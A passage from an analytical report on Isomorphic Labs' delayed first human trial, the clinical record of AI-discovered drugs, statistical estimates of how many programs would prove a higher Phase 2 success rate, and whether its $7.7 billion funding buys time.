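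A partner can benefit from such a collaboration long before then. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, points out that early gains from working with AI companies need no trial results, so large drug makers can act on them first. Merck will know within a few years whether IsoDDE's molecules are better than those of its own chemists, and whether they took less time to find. Ellis-Taitt also thinks that smaller specialist companies have only a short time to show that they offer something the big AI laboratories can't build or buy. Isomorphic is at less risk than most because it has Alphabet's backing and $5 billion in new money, but its partners will also compare what it offers with what those laboratories can build or buy.

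## The first human trial and the clinical record of AI-designed drugs, 2025 to December 2026

Isomorphic's partners and investors have judged its molecules by computer predictions and laboratory results. By December 5, 2026, the company had not announced an application to test a drug in people or a first dose, although Demis Hassabis had twice set targets for starting trials in 2025 or 2026. Other companies have been testing drugs found or designed with AI in people since 2020. Their mixed results are the best available guide to what Isomorphic can expect.

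### Isomorphic's trial dates

At a panel in Davos in January 2025, Hassabis gave the first date for human trials. He said he hoped to see AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of the year, adding, "That's the plan," according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025).

Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, sounded just as confident in July. He told Nolan in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* (2025) that trials were the next big milestone, and that the company was hiring for them and "getting very close." Clinical Trials Arena reported that he also confirmed cancer drugs would be tested first.

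Isomorphic began no human trials in 2025. In Davos on January 20, 2026, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, which Reuters described as a delay in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He later said his earlier forecast had meant the first preclinical candidate, but that is hard to reconcile with what he said on the panel, and Murdoch was still talking about human trials six months after the panel. The explanation does fit the new date, because a company that chose its first candidate around the end of 2025 would need about a year for safety studies if it moved quickly. Preclinical work takes 31 months on average in Sertkaya and colleagues' data.

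In April 2026 Max Jaderberg, who had succeeded Murdoch as president, told the WIRED Health conference in London that Isomorphic was preparing for human trials. He gave no firm timeline, according to the news site Mugglehead. On November 2 he said the company's drugs were still preclinical. Dina also quotes his claim that "Our hypothesis has been proven". He then said preclinical data were helping the company prepare for clinical development.

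Two weeks later, Hassabis came close to giving up the 2026 target. Dina reports that he declined to give Bloomberg an updated date, but said the company's regulatory submissions were on track and it would have more to announce in 2027. In the United States, a company must wait 30 days after filing an Investigational New Drug application before giving anyone the drug, so Isomorphic would have to file by about December 1 to start a trial there by December 31. It could have filed without saying so, because the FDA keeps these applications confidential. It could also start in Australia, where small companies often run their first trials because approval is quicker. Still, a first dose in 2027 looks more likely.

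A delay of a year or two is common in drug development, but it matters more at Isomorphic than at most companies because Isomorphic told Parliament that AI could cut the search for targets and candidates from six years to months. If the company chose its first candidate around the end of 2025, it took nearly five years from its founding, not much less than the industry average. That timeline is a little unfair as a test of IsoDDE, since Isomorphic spent much of it building its models and hiring chemists. Programs started after the engine was working are a better test of its speed, but Isomorphic has not published their start dates.

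### How AI-designed drugs have done in people

As of October 2026, the FDA had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But several had produced results in patients. The table shows six, chosen because the companies used AI in different ways.

| Drug | Company | Main use of AI | Disease | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
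| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Better lung function at the highest dose in Phase 2a; now in Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | Takeda (discovered by Nimbus) | Designing the molecule, together with physics simulation | Psoriasis | Beat placebo in Phase 3; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Finding a use for an existing molecule | Cerebral cavernous malformation | Safe, but no lasting benefit; Recursion dropped it |
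| REC-4881 | Recursion | Finding a use for an existing molecule | Familial adenomatous polyposis | Fewer or smaller polyps in a small trial without placebo |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | Choosing the target | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Did not get past an early trial |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Choosing the target | Eczema | Safe, but no better than placebo in Phase 2a |

#### Rentosertib

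Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients gradually lose the ability to breathe. Insilico used AI to identify a protein, TNIK, as a possible cause of the scarring, then used generative AI to design a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks it. Rentosertib is therefore a test of both steps, whereas most AI companies have relied on AI for only one.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the Phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to 12 weeks of placebo or the drug at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the most common reasons patients stopped treatment.

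The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in those on placebo. Results for the two lower schedules were much closer to placebo. An increase is surprising because the established drugs for this disease only slow the decline.

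Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so the difference of about 119 milliliters between the highest dose and placebo could be partly or wholly due to chance. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Combining the two gives a rough interval for the difference of −10 to 250 milliliters, which includes zero. Taking 30 milligrams twice a day also did much less than taking 60 milligrams once a day, although the total daily dose was the same. That may reflect how the drug works or how much results vary in small groups.

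The Phase 3 trial should settle the question. Insilico Medicine, which calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, announced that the first patient had received a dose on September 9, 2026. The trial will enroll 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, both more than four times the figures for the earlier trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

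Insilico's drug entered Phase 1 in early 2022 and took more than four and a half years to reach Phase 3. If approval comes in 2029 or 2030, human testing and review will have taken about eight years. AI doesn't seem to have shortened the trials, though it may have made the search for the molecule much faster.

#### Recursion, Verge and BenevolentAI

Recursion's best-known results come from finding new uses for existing molecules. One of these, REC-994, was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. Recursion tested it in 62 patients for a year and reported that it was safe and that brain scans showed early signs of lesions shrinking in patients taking the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm those signs, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

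REC-4881 has done better. It treats familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that causes hundreds of bowel polyps, which can become cancerous. In December 2025, Recursion reported that the total size of the polyps had fallen by a median of 43% in 12 patients after 13 weeks. The trial had no placebo group, but these polyps rarely disappear on their own, so the result is more persuasive than it would be for a disease like eczema, which comes and goes. The result is little evidence of AI's ability to design molecules, because Takeda had already made the drug.

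Verge Genomics used machine learning on tissue from patients to find a target for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists Verge's drug, VRG50635, among the field's high-profile setbacks because it never got beyond an early-stage trial. The failure of BenevolentAI's eczema cream, BEN-2293, started the company's decline in 2023. Patients tolerated the cream well, but it did not reduce itching or inflammation more than placebo.

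Better molecular design probably could not have prevented the failures of REC-994 and BEN-2293. Both were safe enough to keep testing, but neither helped patients. Isomorphic's engine can make a molecule fit its target more tightly without making the target more relevant to the disease. This is presumably one reason the company added research into the causes of disease to its plans in November.

#### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-designed"

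Zasocitinib is the most advanced drug in the table, but the case for including it is the weakest. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive inflammation in psoriasis. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) reported on a Phase 2b trial with 259 patients in JAMA Dermatology. After 12 weeks, 68% of those taking 15 milligrams a day had improved by at least 75% on the standard severity score, compared with 6% on placebo. Takeda, which had bought the drug from the American company Nimbus for $4 billion upfront, announced in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in Phase 3.

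Nimbus found zasocitinib using physics-based simulation and machine learning, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which describes the AI label as contested even for this leading candidate. The simulations came from Schrödinger, whose software Isomorphic used as the benchmark for IsoDDE's predictions of binding strength. Zasocitinib counts as AI-designed if the term covers any drug that depended heavily on computer predictions, but not if a model that has learned from data must do most of the design. There is no agreed definition, and the choice determines whether "AI-designed" drugs have already succeeded in Phase 3.

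Nimbus's approach matters more than the label for judging Isomorphic. Nimbus chose TYK2, a target that scientists already had good reason to trust, because people with certain variants of the TYK2 gene are less likely to develop psoriasis and Bristol Myers Squibb's own TYK2 drug was well ahead in trials. The hard part was blocking TYK2 without also blocking closely related proteins, because blocking those can cause serious side effects. To do this, Nimbus needed accurate predictions of binding. If IsoDDE can make equally good predictions faster and without an experimental structure, as the February benchmarks suggest, Isomorphic could repeat this success on other well-understood targets.

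However, accurate binding predictions do not guarantee a safe drug. Schrödinger used the same kind of simulation to design its own leukemia drug, SGR-2921. It stopped development in August 2025 after concluding that the drug had contributed to the deaths of two patients in a Phase 1 trial.

### Success rates in Phase 1 and Phase 2

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues made the first systematic count of trial outcomes for AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1, 21 (88%) were successful, far above the usual rate. Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, four (40%) were successful, about the same rate as for ordinary drugs.

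The samples are small, especially for Phase 2. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 68% to 97% in Phase 1 and 12% to 74% in Phase 2. If AI-discovered drugs were no better than the average drug in Chancellor's data, which passes Phase 2 28% of the time, a group of ten would still produce four or more successes about 30% of the time. If their true success rate were 60%, ten drugs would produce four or fewer successes about 17% of the time. The study is therefore compatible both with AI making no difference in Phase 2 and with AI doubling the success rate.

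The Phase 1 result is statistically much stronger, but it has several possible explanations. AI may help chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body breaks down too fast, which is plausible because companies have plenty of laboratory data on these properties to train their models. But the count also included existing drugs that companies had matched to new diseases, and doctors often already know that such drugs are reasonably safe. A young company with one or two drugs also has strong reasons to continue after Phase 1 when a large drug maker with dozens might stop. Since a "pass" means only that the company continued, some of the difference may come from the companies' decisions rather than their molecules.

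Even if the whole Phase 1 advantage is real, most drugs entering trials would still fail. With an 88% pass rate in Phase 1 and Chancellor's rates for the later stages, about 12% would reach the market, compared with 6.7% today. That would be a large improvement for the industry.

Newer reports have not changed the picture much. In July 2026 Bilodeau wrote that few AI drugs had reached trials, and that those that had tended to do better than other drugs in Phase 1 but might not keep that advantage in later testing. Adding recent results to the 2024 count would not help much either, because the success rate would depend on which drugs were counted as AI drugs. If one of the four Phase 2 successes in the 2024 count were excluded as not really an AI drug, the Phase 2 success rate would fall from 40% to 33%.

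To explain the pattern, David Shaywitz argues in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that AI does best when it has many relevant observations, a clear goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Protein structure prediction met these conditions unusually well. Decades of experiments had supplied correct answers, and proteins from very different species fold in similar enough ways for a model to learn from all of them. It is much harder to learn whether a drug will help a patient. Finding out takes years and costs millions of dollars, and laboratory measurements are often poor substitutes. A result from one type of cell at one dose may not hold in another laboratory, let alone in a person.

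Shaywitz and his co-authors, led by Andreas Bender, modeled what would happen if AI improved the speed, cost or success rate of each stage of drug development by the same amount. Raising the clinical success rate, especially around Phase 2, had the greatest effect. Yet most AI work concentrates on the early search for molecules, where data are plentiful. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. He adds that genomics, recombinant proteins and high-throughput screening were important advances but did not obviously make the industry as a whole more productive.

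Isomorphic would probably answer that its models do much more than search for a first molecule, and that poor molecules cause more Phase 2 failures than people think, because side effects can keep the dose too low for a fair test. The argument is reasonable, and zasocitinib supports it to some extent, but nobody knows how many Phase 2 failures it explains. Only Phase 2 results can show whether Isomorphic's drugs fail less often.

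### How many programs would show an effect

It would take a surprising number of trials to find out. Suppose that 30% of ordinary drugs pass Phase 2, which lies between Chancellor's 28% and the roughly 33% that AIAIAI.FYI quotes from the FDA. An observer wants to know whether Isomorphic's drugs do better. The observer is willing to accept a 5% risk of being fooled by luck if they are no better, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Using the normal approximation, the number of programs that have to finish Phase 2 is

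n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the ordinary success rate of 30% and p₁ is Isomorphic's true rate. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For a true rate of 60%, the top of the fraction is 1.166 and the bottom is 0.3, so n is about 15. For a true rate of 40%, the top is the same and the bottom is only 0.1. The difference is a third as large, so the observer needs nine times as many programs, or about 136.

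Many programs fail before they finish Phase 2, so a company has to start more than it expects to finish. The table uses pass rates of 68% for preclinical work and 60% for Phase 1, and average costs in 2018 dollars, all from Sertkaya and colleagues.

| True Phase 2 success rate | Programs that must finish Phase 2 | Programs to start | Cost to the end of Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 37 | $0.9 billion |
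| 50% | 35 | 86 | $2.2 billion |
| 40% | 136 | 333 | $8.4 billion |

To rule out luck, at least eight of 15 programs would have to pass Phase 2. Isomorphic has a little more than 20 programs, of which about eight would finish Phase 2 at the usual rates. At least six of those eight would have to pass to meet the same standard. Even a company with a true success rate of 60% would manage that less than a third of the time. So Isomorphic's current programs could easily do very well without proving that its engine improves the odds.

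Raising the Phase 2 success rate from 30% to 40% would let a drug company get a third more drugs through Phase 2 for the same money. But proving an improvement of that size this way would cost more than the $7.7 billion Isomorphic has raised. Unless the improvement is enormous, investors will have to decide whether the platform works long before there are enough trial results to show it statistically.

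The real numbers could be even higher, because the calculation assumes that programs succeed or fail independently. Isomorphic's programs all depend on the same models, so one systematic error could cause several to fail at once. The right comparison also depends on the diseases and targets a company chooses. A company that works mostly on cancer should expect a success rate below 30%, while one that chooses targets other companies have already tested should expect a higher rate. Isomorphic could make the comparison much easier by publishing a list of its programs, with the disease and target of each, before their results arrive, because outsiders will otherwise hear mainly about the ones that go well.

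Pooling drugs from many AI companies would provide a larger sample sooner. But it would combine drugs developed using IsoDDE, Recursion's photographs of cells, and Insilico's models for choosing targets, and a good average might hide large differences between these methods.

### What Isomorphic's first trial can show

Isomorphic's first trial will be small and will measure how the drug behaves in the body and which doses patients can safely tolerate, as MoveTheNeedle.news explains. The drug will be for cancer if the company keeps to its 2025 plan, but its November announcement mentioned positive preclinical results in both cancer and immunology. The disease area affects how much the trial can show about whether the drug works. In immunology, the first people to take a drug are often healthy volunteers, whose blood can show whether the drug reaches and affects its target but not whether it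 relieves a disease. Phase 1 cancer trials usually enroll patients whose other treatments have stopped working, so doctors can also see whether their tumors shrink.

The trial will test some of the properties that Isomorphic's AI agents optimize, such as how well the body absorbs a drug. If, before the trial, the company recorded its predictions of the right dose, the level of the drug in the blood and the likely side effects, and published them with the results, outsiders could see how accurate they were. That would be informative even with 30 patients. The predictions could prove accurate even if the drug failed because its target was wrong.

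Outsiders would learn much less from a simple pass. Suppose someone thinks the engine is equally likely to make drugs much better or to make no difference. Suppose also that a much better drug has an 88% chance of passing Phase 1, as in the 2024 count, and an ordinary drug has a 60% chance. If Isomorphic's first drug passes, this person should raise the probability that the engine works from 50% to only about 59%, because ordinary drugs usually pass too. If it fails, the probability should fall to about 23%, a much larger change.

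In Phase 2, a pass and a failure would shift the probability by more similar amounts. With success rates of 60% and 30%, a pass would raise it from 50% to 67% and a failure would lower it to 36%, so one Phase 2 result would still not settle the matter.

Every pass counts equally in these figures, but a very strong result can be convincing with very few patients. When doctors first tested the leukemia drug imatinib at useful doses, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients. If Isomorphic's first cancer drug shrank most patients' tumors, it would be valuable, and some of the usual doubts about early results would not apply.

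The strength of such a result as evidence about the engine would depend on the target. If other companies had already made good drugs against the same protein, the trial would show that Isomorphic could make one too. If chemists had tried for decades and failed to find any molecule that blocked the protein, even a modest response in patients would suggest that IsoDDE could do something new. Isomorphic has an incentive to start with an easier target, since another failure by a well-known AI company would be embarrassing, but outsiders would learn less about the engine from that trial.

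Isomorphic's leaders do not consider a single drug enough. "This isn't about developing therapeutics for a particular indication or target," Jaderberg said on a podcast quoted by GEN. Hassabis writes on the company's website that success means a systematic way to design medicines for many diseases. A first trial can show that the company is able to get one molecule into people, and possibly that the molecule is good, but not that its success rate is higher or that its next program will be faster.

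The useful results will also take years. If Isomorphic gives the first dose in the first half of 2027, then by Sertkaya and colleagues' averages Phase 2 would start in late 2028, Phase 3 would start around the end of 2030, and approval would come in 2034. Cancer drugs can reach approval sooner, because the FDA sometimes approves them based on tumor shrinkage in a Phase 2 trial while the company continues to collect evidence on survival. The first signs of whether a drug works in cancer patients could come within a year or two of the first dose. But fifteen Phase 2 results are unlikely before the 2030s, even if Isomorphic starts several trials a year.

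Other companies will have results before Isomorphic does. The FDA is due to decide in early 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib, perhaps before Isomorphic has treated anyone, and the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib could finish before the end of the decade. A success for rentosertib would be good evidence that AI can choose a new target, which Isomorphic's benchmarks don't settle, but it would not show that Isomorphic can do so.

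### Whether $7.7 billion buys time

Isomorphic has enough money to wait. If it spent roughly $0.9 billion a year, ten times its estimated 2024 loss, $7.7 billion would last about eight years. At an average pace of development, that would be long enough to get its first drug, and probably several others, through Phase 2. Alphabet also keeps control, so impatient investors cannot force Isomorphic to sell itself or cut its research, as shareholders in a listed company might.

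The money also lets Isomorphic run many programs at once. A biotech with one drug can go out of business through bad luck, even if its method is good. Isomorphic could afford the 37 programs in the table several times over, so a real improvement in success rates would have a better chance of showing in its results. It is currently limited by how many good programs it has rather than by the cost of testing them.

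One drawback of so much cash is that Isomorphic's investors have paid for many stages in advance and cannot stop paying when results are poor, so its managers have to decide for themselves when to stop a drug. They can keep a disappointing drug going for years, and each decision to continue would count as another "pass" in the statistics. If the company stopped weak drugs early and explained why, that would be one of the better signs that it trusts its other programs.

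It has also changed the company's plans for its drugs. In July 2025, Nolan reported that Isomorphic aimed to license its own drugs to other companies after early-stage trials. Larger companies would then have paid for the most expensive trials, and the price they offered would have shown outsiders how independent buyers valued the results. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs described building "scalable AI-first translational and clinical development infrastructure", which suggests that it may keep some drugs for longer. Isomorphic would then earn more from a success but bear more of the cost of a failure, and outsiders would lose one way to check its judgment.

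The new money may increase the pressure on Isomorphic because it came at a high valuation. The November investors reportedly valued the company at $50 billion, so they need many successful drugs to make a good return, whereas investors in an ordinary biotech may need only one. Employees who hold shares at that price will also want it to rise. Isomorphic will struggle to raise more at a higher valuation on preclinical data alone, particularly if Eluri is right that investors are turning toward companies with drugs in trials. The company does not need another round soon, but its shareholders will eventually want to sell.

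Hassabis's missed dates add to this pressure, though perhaps less than one might expect. Investors put in $2.1 billion after the first date had passed and another $5 billion shortly before the second, so the delays evidently did not deter them. They may have seen preclinical data that explained the delay. Patients and the company are also better off if Isomorphic spends another six months on safety studies than if it starts a trial early to meet a date mentioned on a panel.

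On balance, the money probably gives Isomorphic more time, at least until the first Phase 2 results. Before then, a single bad trial would damage its reputation but leave it with billions of dollars and more than a dozen other programs. Exscientia and BenevolentAI had no such protection. A run of Phase 2 failures around 2030 would be much harder to explain away, because by then Isomorphic would have had the money and time to show that its drugs were better.
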